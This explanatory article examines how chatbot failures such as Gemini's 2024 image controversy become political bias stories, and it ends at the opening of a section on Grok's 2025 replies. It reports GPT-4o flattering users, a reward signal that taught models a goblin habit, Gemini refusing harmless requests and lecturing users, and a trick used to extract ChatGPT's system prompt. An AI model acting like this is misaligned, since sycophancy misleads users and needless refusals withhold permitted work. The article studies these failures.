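# Chatbot misbehavior treated as political bias: Gemini in 2024, Grok in 2025 and the argument over "woke AI"

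## How developers steer chatbots, and how a failure becomes a political story

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, made such programs popular. Its rivals include Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Each runs on a large language model, a very large network of numbers that produces text a word or so at a time. Almost from the start, American commentators and politicians have complained that chatbots lean to one political side, and they have often taken a chatbot's strange public behavior as proof. Especially wide arguments followed in February 2024, when Gemini drew racially diverse soldiers of the Nazi era, and in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in answers about unrelated subjects.

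A chatbot can seem politically biased because its developer built in a political agenda, or because the developer wanted one thing and got another. Many critics concluded that there was an agenda, but the two cases look much alike from the outside. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers can shape a chatbot's behavior.

### Where a developer can intervene

Developers train chatbots rather than writing their answers in advance. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a public explanation of ChatGPT's behavior, says the process is more like training a dog than ordinary programming. Developers can intervene at four main points, which differ considerably in speed and precision.

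The deepest level at which developers can steer a chatbot is its training data. In "pre-training", a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. It picks up grammar, facts, some ability to reason, and some of the prejudices of the people who wrote the text. A developer can add or remove material, but has to retrain the model to see the effect, which can take months for a large model. Developers also cannot easily trace an answer to a particular document.

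Fine-tuning, further training that adjusts a finished model's behavior, is quicker. In 2023 OpenAI had human reviewers rate possible answers according to written guidelines. Some guidelines were narrow (refuse requests for illegal content) and some very broad (avoid taking positions on controversial topics). Reviewers can rate only a sample, and the model generalizes from their ratings to everything else users type. By 2025 the method was more elaborate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a set of "reward signals", scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and so on. The company weights and combines these scores, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's behavior within weeks or months, accurately in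 cases that resemble the examples but with uncertain results in others.

A system prompt is a far faster way to steer a chatbot. It is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. To change it, the developer edits the text, and the new version can take effect the same evening.

Prompt rewriting changes or adds to a user's request before it reaches the model that fulfills it. It is routine in image generation, where short requests tend to produce dull pictures. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a tool that adds detail to requests and is on by default for several of Google's image models. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the same practice, and according to OpenAI's current documentation, the main model revises image requests automatically. When a language model does the rewriting under written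 instructions, a developer can change those instructions about as fast as a system prompt. Users may never know that their requests were rewritten. OpenAI lets software developers read the revised text, while Google's tool returns it only when the original request is shorter than 30 words.

Developers can word written instructions precisely, but they can't control the effects as precisely. A rule in an ordinary program does nothing outside the condition the programmer specified. To a language model, an instruction is more text, and the response depends on everything training has put into the model. The instruction also applies to cases its author didn't have in mind. Suppose a developer sees too many gloomy kitchens and tells the rewriter to make every kitchen bright and modern. Eventually a user will ask for a kitchen in a medieval castle and get one with a steel refrigerator.

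OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how several of the company's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. OpenAI later found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, a setting that accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The published part of that setting's system prompt calls for playful language and doesn't mention creatures. But the prompt was only part of the explanation. During training, OpenAI had also used a reward signal to encourage the nerdy style, and in 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, this signal favored answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin over answers that didn't. The habit then spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the Nerdy setting. OpenAI thinks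 that reusing the model's own answers as training examples contributed to the spread.

The goblin case is useful because presumably no one at OpenAI was trying to promote goblins. A habit that seems political could develop the same way, without anyone intending it.

### Three senses of "control"

When people ask whether a company controls its chatbot, they may mean any of three things.

*Control of output* means that the model behaves as its developer intended. Suppose a company reviews and releases an update meant to make its chatbot polite, finds the chatbot calling every customer "Your Majesty", and withdraws the update within the hour. The company has lost only control of output.

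*Control of changes* means that only authorized and reviewed changes reach the public system. If an engineer skips the review to correct the chatbot's date format, and the correction is exactly what the company wanted, the engineer breaches only this control.

The *ability to stop* means the developer can halt or reverse a behavior once someone notices it. A company gives this up when it publishes a model for anyone to download, even a carefully reviewed and well-behaved one, because it cannot recall the copies.

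Real failures are often mixed. If the engineer had slipped in a line praising a candidate for mayor, the model might have followed it exactly and still given answers the company never intended.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a fairly clear example of a developer losing control of its chatbot's output. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. According to OpenAI, several changes that each looked beneficial on their own seem to have combined badly. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and together they weakened the main signal that had held flattery in check. The update had gone through OpenAI's review, and the results of the company's tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company finished the release on a Friday,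 decided by Sunday that the behavior was wrong, and edited the system prompt that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

So the safeguard worked, though a few days late. It worked less well with the goblins. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it resorted to a written instruction to suppress the creatures in Codex, its programming tool. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose, though neither is especially flattering.

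Failures this mild interest people who worry about more capable systems because such failures may serve as a *warning shot*, a limited AI failure that could alert people to a larger danger. A stray goblin harms nobody, but the same gap between what a developer rewards and what a model learns could do real damage in a system that runs a power grid. An incident works as a warning only if people notice the weakness it shares with the larger danger, and most people who hear about a chatbot's misbehavior hear a story about who did what, with nothing about reward signals.

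### Two frames for one failure

In *Framing*, Robert Entman (1993) explains how such stories work. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame defines a problem, identifies a cause, passes a moral judgment and suggests a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, in which certain foreign civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, the moral judgment was a condemnation of atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

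Frames also work by omission. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The program with the certain result was chosen by 72 percent of people when the description gave the number saved (200), but by only 22 percent when it gave the number who would die (400). Entman's caution about frames applies here too. Finding one in a text does not show that readers have accepted it, since they bring ideas of their own.

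Arguments about chatbots often explain a failure in one of two ways. In the *bias frame*, the failure results from political values that the developer holds or serves. In the *control frame*, it is a sign that the developer could not reliably produce or protect the behavior it wanted. Either frame could be applied to a hypothetical recipe chatbot that answers every request for a barbecue menu with grilled vegetables and a paragraph about the climate.

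| | Bias frame | Control frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The chatbot preaches environmental politics to people who asked for ribs. | The chatbot does something its developer did not want. |
| Cause | The staff hold these views, or the company is courting people who do. | An instruction meant for vegetarians reached everyone, and the tests missed it. |
| Moral judgment | The company is abusing its position to push an opinion. | The company was careless to release a product it could not predict. |
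| Remedy | Change the values: new staff, a rule of neutrality, a rival chatbot. | Improve the testing, the review of changes and the means of reversing them. |

Both readings can be true. A staff with green sympathies might write the instruction, fail to notice how one-sided it is, and then be as surprised as anyone when the chatbot applies it to the barbecue. Telling the readings apart mostly requires evidence about intention, such as the wording of the instruction, the guidelines for reviewers and the record of who approved what. Outsiders seldom have more than a screenshot when the argument starts.

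A political agenda and poor control over a chatbot need different remedies. A company could replace its entire staff and still not know what its next update will do, while better control would let a developer with an agenda impose it more precisely.

### Culture war and party cues

Entman describes culture as the stock of frames that people commonly invoke. American politics had a frame suited to chatbot failures, the culture war, well before those failures became political stories. In *Culture Wars* (1991), the sociologist James Davison Hunter argued that disputes over abortion, arts funding, gay rights and much else belonged to a single struggle over the meaning of America. *The American Battlefield*, First Things' review of the book, quotes his definition of cultural conflict as "political and social hostility rooted in different systems of moral understanding". A *culture war*, in this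 sense, is a conflict between moral visions that makes separate issues part of one fight. Hunter's "orthodox" side looks to inherited standards for guidance, while his "progressivist" side treats the past partly as a source of oppression and values experiment and inclusion.

Other social scientists disputed that any such war existed. Paul DiMaggio and colleagues found no dramatic polarization of public opinion on social issues, except on abortion. In *The Enduring Culture War*, Hunter (2006) replied that surveys of individual attitudes are a poor measure of culture, which also includes institutions, symbols, and the elites who supply its guiding stories. Both sides could be right about chatbots, because leaders and commentators may be fighting hard over them while most of the public has hardly formed a view.

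On subjects like that, people often follow *party cues*, signals about where their party or its leaders stand. Barber and Pope (2019) tested this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, using the fact that Donald Trump had taken both conservative and liberal positions on policy. People who knew little about politics, strong Republicans and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to accept his position, whether it was conservative or liberal. An experiment described on an LSE blog (2017) found that cues had stronger effects when people read that the parties were highly polarized.

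People don't follow party cues blindly. In two experiments, Bullock (2011) found that people rarely have information about a policy, but when they do, it moves them at least as much as cues from party elites. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, likewise found that information weakens the influence of cues, while thinking harder does not do so by itself. This is discouraging for chatbot failures, because the relevant information is usually internal to the company.

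AI began as an issue without settled cues from the parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 American state legislators and studied bills from 2019 to 2022, and found broad support across parties for early AI rules. They list competing definitions of the problem among the things that can end such agreement, since tying AI to an issue that a party already owns brings in the existing dispute over that issue.

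The public may slowly be coming to see chatbots as partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. The chatbot tried to change their minds. Most people in the control group had no strong opinion about its politics. Others first read that its training data favored sources on the side of the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent (plausible range 16 to 40 percent), and people who saw it argued back more. No party leader delivered the message, so this is not quite a test of party cues, but it suggests that a chatbot can easily be made to seem partisan.

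### The first "woke AI" complaints

Within three months of ChatGPT's release, people were complaining that it was "woke", a usually scornful word for socially progressive. Fox News reported that it refused to write a story in which Trump lost the 2020 election because of fraud, but wrote one in which the Georgia Democrat Stacey Abrams lost because of voter suppression. At the start of February 2023, a tweet seen 29 million times showed it declining to write a poem about Trump's positive attributes but writing one about Joe Biden's. AlterNet recounts that ChatGPT also said that month that uttering a racial slur is never morally acceptable, even to stop an atomic bomb, an answer Musk called "Concerning."

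Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* quoted a critic who said that someone seemed to have a "thumb on the scale". People at OpenAI told the same reporter that no rule about Trump existed and that they could not explain the refusal. They had an interest in saying so, but Semafor offered a plausible explanation: raters had marked down inflammatory answers, and text about Trump is full of inflammatory language. The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Laura Ingraham Claims ChatGPT Has Anti-Trump Bias* reported that Ingraham had warned on television of a "tool of the Left".

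OpenAI replied on February 16 that many of the complaints were valid. It published part of its guidelines, which told reviewers not to favor any political group, and called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". It also promised users more say over ChatGPT's behavior. ChatGPT still refused to write the Trump poem when researchers at Brookings tested it in mid-April, but it wrote the poem in early May.

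## Gemini's images of people, February 2024

Early complaints about ChatGPT were mostly about refusals, and readers had to compare two answers to see the problem. In February 2024, critics of Google's Gemini could point to images it had generated, which people could judge at a glance.

Google released the chatbot in 2023 under the name Bard. It changed the name to Gemini on February 8, 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024). Around the start of February, Google also added image generation to the chatbot, including images of people. It withdrew the ability to generate images of people before the end of the month.

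### From launch to withdrawal

The uproar began in the feature's third week. Slashdot's *Google Admits Gemini Is 'Missing the Mark' With Image Generation* traces it to a post on X in which requests for Australian, American, British and German women had all produced women with darker skin. Google's product lead Jack Krawczyk pointed out that this is not incorrect in itself.

The historical pictures were harder to defend. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a viral post in which a request for a Founding Father produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, another dark-skinned man and an Asian man, all in colonial dress. The same account asked for a pope and got an Indian woman and a Black man. Other users posted images of medieval British kings and German soldiers of 1943 with similarly unlikely ancestry. Some of these images are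 more plausible than they look, though the German soldiers are harder to justify. The Post noted that several cardinals then considered contenders for the papacy were Black Africans, and that there is archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

Google responded on X on Wednesday, February 21, saying that drawing a wide range of people was generally good because people around the world use Gemini, but that the feature was "missing the mark here." On Thursday, it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people and promised an improved version soon (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). On Friday, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published a longer explanation.

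By then users had moved on to Gemini's written answers, and they posted new screenshots over the weekend. On Tuesday, February 27, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff a memo, which Albergotti (2024) printed in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*. Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and he promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more thorough testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*, reported on March 4 that Google's cofounder Sergey Brin had said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation." Brin blamed mostly a lack of thorough testing.

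About six months later, in August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that it was bringing back images of people with a newer image model, Imagen 3. Paying subscribers got them first, and only in English. Google said that it had improved its test sets, used red-teaming (having people try to provoke failures) and drawn up clear principles for the product.

Google could therefore still stop the behavior. It did so within about two days of the first viral posts, although this meant disabling all images of people, including ordinary ones such as dog walkers. The viral posts are a collection of failures, and nobody outside Google knows what share of requests they represent. On the morning of the pause, or shortly before, a Washington Post reporter tried six everyday requests, including ones for an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and Gemini drew white people in response.

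### A correction without exceptions

Google was trying to solve a real problem. An image model learns from enormous numbers of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. When someone asks for a doctor, it draws the kind of doctor most common in pictures with similar captions. It may do so nearly every time, so a group that is a majority in the training data can make up almost all of the output. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times. All 20 people it drew appeared to be white, young and male, and they shared a hairstyle.

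The exaggeration can also contradict the facts. Washington Post reporters found that another model, Stable Diffusion XL, drew only non-white people when asked for a person receiving social services. In the most recent census survey, 63 percent of Americans receiving food stamps were white.

Editing users' requests costs far less than retraining a model on better data. OpenAI began doing this in July 2022, after critics complained about an earlier version of DALL-E. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) explains that OpenAI's system inserted words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" into requests without telling the user. The results were awkward at first, but OpenAI was a smaller company and fewer people were paying attention.

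Google has explained its correction only in general terms. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user who asks for football players, or for someone walking a dog, probably doesn't want people of a single ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model also became much more cautious over time than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

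The tuning could help one request and ruin another. Suppose that without tuning, an image model draws nine out of ten dog walkers as white. The developer adds a rule that inserts one of five ethnicities, chosen with equal probability, into every request for a person. Each group then makes up about a fifth of the dog walkers. That mix may not match any actual city, but someone who just wanted a picture of a dog walker has little reason to object.

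The same rule would get about four pictures in five wrong if a user asked for a German soldier in 1943, because nearly all of those soldiers were white. If the chatbot shows four pictures at a time, as Gemini did for the Founding Father, the chance that all four are right is one in 625. Google's actual tuning must have been less crude, or the Post's reporter would probably not have got white engineers and teachers. But a user looking for an absurd picture would still find one quickly.

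Raghavan named two kinds of request that should have been exempt from showing a range of people: those that specify a type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and those set in a particular culture or period. To apply the second exemption, the system has to recognize the setting. A request for "a soldier" should produce a range of people, but a request for "a German soldier in 1943" should not, although the two differ by only a few words.

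In the other failure Raghavan described, an excess of caution, Gemini refused to draw anything. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024), a New York Times column by Ross Douthat, describes Gemini refusing users' requests for images of white groups but not of groups of other races. UnHerd reported that the refusals came with a lecture on how such requests reinforce harmful stereotypes. This points to a different mechanism, since a rule that adds variety to pictures would not produce a lecture. Raghavan said that Google never wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group, but he didn't explain why the extra caution affected one group so heavily.

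### The hidden words

Many people immediately concluded that Google was secretly adding words to users' requests. Raghavan didn't mention this in his explanation, and Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. The evidence comes from other sources and varies a lot in quality.

Users tested whether a hidden step was adding words to their requests by ending them with the unfinished phrase "with a sign that says". Any words added to the end would complete the phrase, and the image model would paint them on the sign. In one reported case, a request for a historically accurate medieval English king produced a king whose sign read "black african".

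This trick helps distinguish between two mechanisms that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested to the Post. In the first, Google adds terms to the request, so "portrait of a chef" becomes "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". In the second, Gemini makes perhaps ten pictures for every request, ranks those showing people with darker skin higher, and displays only the top four. Ranking could explain the pictures of the Founding Fathers, but it would not add words to a sign.

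Other users asked Gemini directly. The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story Can’t Get Any Worse* describes a user who requested a leprechaun and, after some prodding, got Gemini to say that it had added words such as "diverse" or "South Asian". This is weak evidence, because a language model pressed to explain itself will often produce a plausible answer whether or not it has access to the facts, and by 2024 there was plenty of text about OpenAI's earlier practice to learn from.

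The Dispatch quoted an instruction that the system allegedly inserts silently, telling the model to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities if I forgot to do so". It also called for equal representation of all groups and forbade any mention of these guidelines. The "I" makes the instruction look as if the user had written it.

If the wording is genuine, it fits the failure rather well. The phrase "If I forgot to do so" makes an exception for prompts that name an ethnicity, such as Raghavan's example of a white veterinarian, but not for historical settings. The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" names no ethnicity, because most people would not think they had to, so the rule applies.

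*Google's Culture of Fear* is the fullest account. Its author, Mike Solana, founded the publication Pirate Wires and said he had spoken to many Google employees. In his account, Gemini passed each request for a picture to a smaller language model whose only job was to rewrite it. Google had trained this smaller model on examples that a third model had written under several pages of diversity guidelines. The rewriter would turn "show me an auto mechanic" into several requests, such as one for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and another for an African American woman holding a wrench, and send them to the image model. One of Solana's sources thought that "probably half of our engineering hours" went into this. Solana named none of his sources and is openly contemptuous of Google's diversity programs, but the engineering he describes is detailed and quite ordinary. Bloomberg also reported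 that Google had modified requests without users' knowledge, according to Albergotti (2024), *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*.

Google confirmed that it had wanted Gemini to show a range of people, that its tuning had applied this where it shouldn't, and that the model had refused too many requests. The tuning very likely worked by adding words to users' prompts, an inference supported by two independent sources, the sign trick and the insiders' accounts. The exact instruction is much less certain.

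Some critics took the secrecy as a sign of bad intent. The Dispatch called it "subterfuge" and thought it made deliberate engineering more plausible. But developers also rewrite requests that have no political content. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E to "generate a banana", the system first expanded the request into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana with a vibrant color and natural curve. Users cannot correct rewriting they cannot see, so people who asked Gemini for Vikings were left to guess at the motives behind the change.

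### The reaction

Elon Musk joined in on the Wednesday night with a cartoon of AI progress as a fork in the road, according to Ars Technica. One path was labeled "Maximum truth-seeking" and had xAI's logo, while the other was labeled "Woke Racist" and had the logos of OpenAI and Gemini. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* reported that he also called Gemini's errors "racist and anti-civilizational".

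On Thursday the New York Post put one of the images on its front page with the headline "History messin'", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, and House Republicans shared the page with the caption "Joe Biden's America". The caption was almost purely a party cue, since it named the Democratic president and made no argument about AI. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, was more specific. In a letter from her office, she asked whether Google would commit to putting factual accuracy before "ideological viewpoints" in training its models. She also complained that Google had made no public statement about Gemini's written answers.

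Those answers changed the argument. In one of the most widely shared, quoted by VentureBeat, Gemini wrote that it was impossible to say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. The Dispatch reported that Gemini had declined to write a job listing for an oil company. It had also suggested that the government might reasonably ban the New York Post, but that the First Amendment protected the New York Times. The New York Times column adds that Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having a large family. It refused to give a recipe for foie gras on ethical grounds, but said that cannibalism involved many shades of gray. The statistician Nate Silver wrote that Gemini had "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors."

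These screenshots are imperfect evidence, because a chatbot can refuse a request once and grant it the next time, and Google was patching answers as they became widely known. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, collected dozens of them in *The Gemini Incident Continues* and tried several of the prompts himself. Gemini still would not recommend eating more meat, but it wrote a birthday toast to Jeff Bezos that it had reportedly refused to write for someone else, and it now made at least a halfhearted case for having children. Mowshowitz still thought the pattern was real, because Gemini kept granting a request from one side and refusing the equivalent request from the other.

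The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that weekend that the outputs were "deliberately programmed with the list of people and ideas its creators hate," VentureBeat reported. In December, according to UnHerd (2024), he told an interviewer, "It's 100% intentional," and said, "That's how you get black George Washington at Google."

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery and generally avoids politics, changed his view within a week. When the questions were only about Gemini's pictures, he thought Google was so afraid of being criticized for bias that it was prepared to falsify history. Gemini's written answers, which included a comparison of libertarians to Stalin, persuaded him that timidity was not the explanation. The following week he blamed Google's culture. He argued that decades of dominance in search had led people there to believe they were obliged to tell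 users what to think. He wanted Google to remove employees who were using its power for a political program, along with the managers who had let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai."

Thompson's second article has all four parts of Entman's definition of a frame, and the remedy it proposes is new people. In his memo, Pichai accepted the critics' word for the problem, "bias", but most of his remedies (launch procedures, tests, red-teaming) would suit a company that had lost control of its product.

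Investors seem to have been alarmed, though how much is unclear. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote of a $90 billion selloff in shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet. After trading opened on Monday, February 26, Mowshowitz found the share price down only 1.5 percent over five days and advised people to calm down. The political effect lasted longer, and a July 2025 executive order cites the images as a reason for new federal rules.

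### The case that Google got what it wanted

The charge of political bias is better supported here than it was with ChatGPT and the Trump poem, because OpenAI denied having any rule about Trump, whereas Google openly said that it had set out to change who appeared in the pictures. Even while apologizing, Krawczyk wrote that Google would "continue to do this for open ended prompts". Google had made a value judgment about whether a picture of a chef, for example, should reflect the chefs in the training data, the chefs in the user's country or all of humanity.

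The errors also leaned in one political direction. If they were random, some should have embarrassed the left. Users found many images of Black Vikings and Asian Founding Fathers, but no comparable number of white Zulu kings. Gemini generated pictures of Black families on request but responded to requests for white families with a lecture. Its written answers on subjects such as oil and meat leaned the same way.

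The failure was also easy to foresee. Silver wrote, in a post that Stratechery reproduced, that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed" and that a request for Vikings is "the base case, not an edge case." Anyone at Google who typed in a few historical subjects before the launch would presumably have seen the problem. According to Solana's sources, the team knew because colleagues had warned it about "overdiversification" in advance. If so, Google had seen pictures like these and released the feature anyway.

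For *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) interviewed several former Google employees who blamed a corporate culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of excellence. A former Google Brain researcher told them, "The model is just a reflection of the people who trained it" (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2024). UnHerd reported that critics also dug up old political posts by Krawczyk.

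This is good evidence that Google had a political aim and pursued it carelessly, but much weaker evidence for Andreessen's claim that someone programmed these results. His claim cannot explain the pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. It is hard to think of a political program they would serve, and people on the left disliked them too. Solana's own sources said the team regarded them as the real disaster because they were offensive to people of color.

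The one-sidedness is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a correction against too many white faces can only overshoot toward too few, whatever the motive behind it. But Google evidently guarded very carefully against pictures that were too white and hardly at all against the opposite mistake, which reflects a judgment about which mistake would be worse.

The written answers are harder to explain, because no one has produced an instruction that would account for them. Gemini had compared a conservative activist to Hitler, and The Dispatch thought it "deeply unlikely" that anyone at Google had told it to. More plausibly, human raters with mostly progressive views had rewarded answers they liked, and the model had generalized from those ratings to subjects nobody had considered. The magazine left open whether the overall slant was deliberate. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Brin said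 that the company wasn't sure why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and that this wasn't intentional. He added that any chatbot, including Grok, would say things that seem far left if people tested it deeply enough. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, each frame would be partly true, because Gemini was politically slanted and Google didn't know why.

### Other explanations at the time

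Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, stayed out of the political argument and wrote in *Has Google gone too woke?* that Gemini was "just lousy software". He approved of what Google was trying to do. He thought a sensible system would show different people for "CEOs from the 1950s" and "CEOs from the present", and would ask when unsure which the user meant, but that current AI was not intelligent enough to do so.

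This explains why the dog walkers came out well and the soldiers badly. It is less clear that the software was really incapable of telling such cases apart. When Casey Newton of Platformer asked Gemini why chatbots add diversity to pictures, its sensible answer included the point that "sometimes specificity is important". Mowshowitz proposed a fix along these lines. Before changing a request, the system could query its own language model about how often one would expect to see a given sort of person in that setting, and adjust the request to match. He suspected that he and one engineer could get this working about 99 percent of the time after a day's work, using a modest amount of computing. ChatGPT, which also rewrote requests for diversity, mostly avoided the historical blunders. It looks as if Gemini could make the necessary judgments and Google's correction bypassed them. Marcus's account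 also doesn't explain why the refusals were so lopsided.

Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, wrote on the day of Pichai's memo that the affair "isn't really about bias". As he understood it, nobody at Google had set out to make the pope a woman, but the company had made technical errors in fine-tuning while trying to reduce bias, and it was moving fast because its competitors were. Three days later he argued more broadly that AI models are so large and complex that nuanced control over their output is extremely hard.

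Albergotti's evidence came from ChatGPT, a competitor of Gemini. A researcher had used a trick to extract ChatGPT's system prompt, which included the instruction that people of the same occupation "should not be the same gender or race". Yet when Albergotti asked for a group of orthopedic surgeons, he got five white men. His requests for Wall Street traders and people playing golf also produced only white people. ChatGPT refused to draw a beautiful white model, and when he asked for a beautiful Black model, it drew women who weren't Black.

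Baum and Villasenor found similar inconsistency in DALL-E a few weeks later. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the hidden rewriting of the prompt added the word "diverse", though slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed much diversity. When they asked for just "rich people", the rewriting did not add the word, and the people in the pictures were white. These tests are small, but they support Albergotti better than anything that happened at Google. OpenAI and Google had the same aim and used much the same method, yet OpenAI got too little diversity and Google got too much, and a company with firm control over its product would not have chosen either result.

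The account is less convincing as a reason to dismiss bias. Google chose the goal that its engineers then missed, and "technical errors" does not explain why the errors got past review. Dave Willner, who had recently run trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, and that the people at Google probably hadn't been given the resources to do it in the time available.

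Margaret Mitchell thought that Google had neglected the right experts. She argued in Time that the first step in building such a system is to list its foreseeable uses, including malicious ones, and decide what it should do in each case. Historical pictures obviously belong on that list, but Google seemed to have taken a "one size fits all" approach. She also explained why Google had prepared for one error and not the other. Its photo software had caused a notorious scandal a few years earlier by labeling Black people as gorillas, so everyone there could imagine headlines about a racist image generator, but nobody had yet experienced headlines about Black Nazis.

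Mitchell's explanation fits the pictures best of all those offered that month. It accounts for Gemini's success with open-ended requests, its failure with historical ones, and the direction of the failure. She was hardly neutral, since Google had fired her after she and her co-lead warned about similar problems in language models, and her remedy was to give more power to people with her kind of expertise. She also said little about the values involved. She thought the developers had got the step of countering white overrepresentation "largely right", which is what Google's critics disputed. Her explanation also concerned the uses of an image generator, so it does not account for what Gemini wrote about meat.

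In *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, an essay for the Australian Academy of the Humanities, Thao Phan asks why so many people saw a plot. She describes both the models and the fixes for them as brittle. Developers add corrections because retraining is impractical, and the corrections break. She argues that commentators who took a broken correction for a "woke conspiracy" were expressing an older fear, familiar from arguments about immigration, that white people are being replaced. She calls this "paranoid whiteness". She also writes that the actual erasure of work by minority employees in AI companies got less attention than the imaginary erasure of white people in generated pictures.

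Phan's argument helps explain why the pictures spread so far and fast, and why some people found them threatening rather than funny. It explains much less about Google. Gemini did refuse to draw white people while drawing others, and people didn't have to be paranoid to notice. Pichai conceded that it had shown bias. The critics were also more varied than Phan allows. Thompson complained that the company wouldn't give people accurate information, and Silver that the product was obviously not ready.

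Mowshowitz tried to avoid choosing between intention and accident, arguing that either would be a dangerous failure in a much more powerful system. He gave the team the benefit of the doubt and thought the results were far from what it had wanted. But if the team had intended them, then the people steering the model had wanted something that served neither Google's shareholders nor its users, and nobody above them had noticed or objected. Knowing how to steer the model would not prevent that kind of failure. He also passed on a related argument from Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit. Wong reasoned that the problem is bigger if Google truly did not intend the pictures, because a capable company had then released a major product without knowing what it would do.

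Mowshowitz found Raghavan's explanation disingenuous because Raghavan took no responsibility for the refusals and did not say how Google could have missed something so conspicuous. He thought the predictability of the pictures was a strong argument that Google had intended them, but he guessed that the people involved had not fully realized what Gemini was producing or foreseen how it would look to everyone else. He also feared that the affair could turn AI into a partisan issue.

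His argument covers more of the facts than the others do, partly because it is built so that every answer counts as a failure. For the same reason, it cannot be used to determine which failure took place. Determining that would require the instructions Google gave the rewriting model, the guidelines for its raters, the results of its tests before the launch, and some record of who saw them. Raghavan's explanation includes none of these. Google later wrote in *Our approach to the Gemini app* that Gemini should follow the user's directions "without conveying a particular opinion or set of beliefs" unless the user asks for one. Google concedes there that it is "challenging" to get language models to consistently give the intended kinds of responses.

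## Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025

For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok answered questions about baseball, HBO and the pope and then added unprompted comments about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. Anyone on X could tag Grok in a public thread and get a public answer, and many users did so to settle arguments. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and had bought X in March 2025. Musk advertised the chatbot as "maximally truth-seeking", unlike his competitors' "woke" chatbots. Grok's critics focused on Musk, whereas Gemini's critics, fifteen months earlier, had to infer the politics of a large and mostly anonymous staff from a set of pictures.

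xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt. It had given much the same explanation three months earlier, for a change that protected Musk.

### The February change

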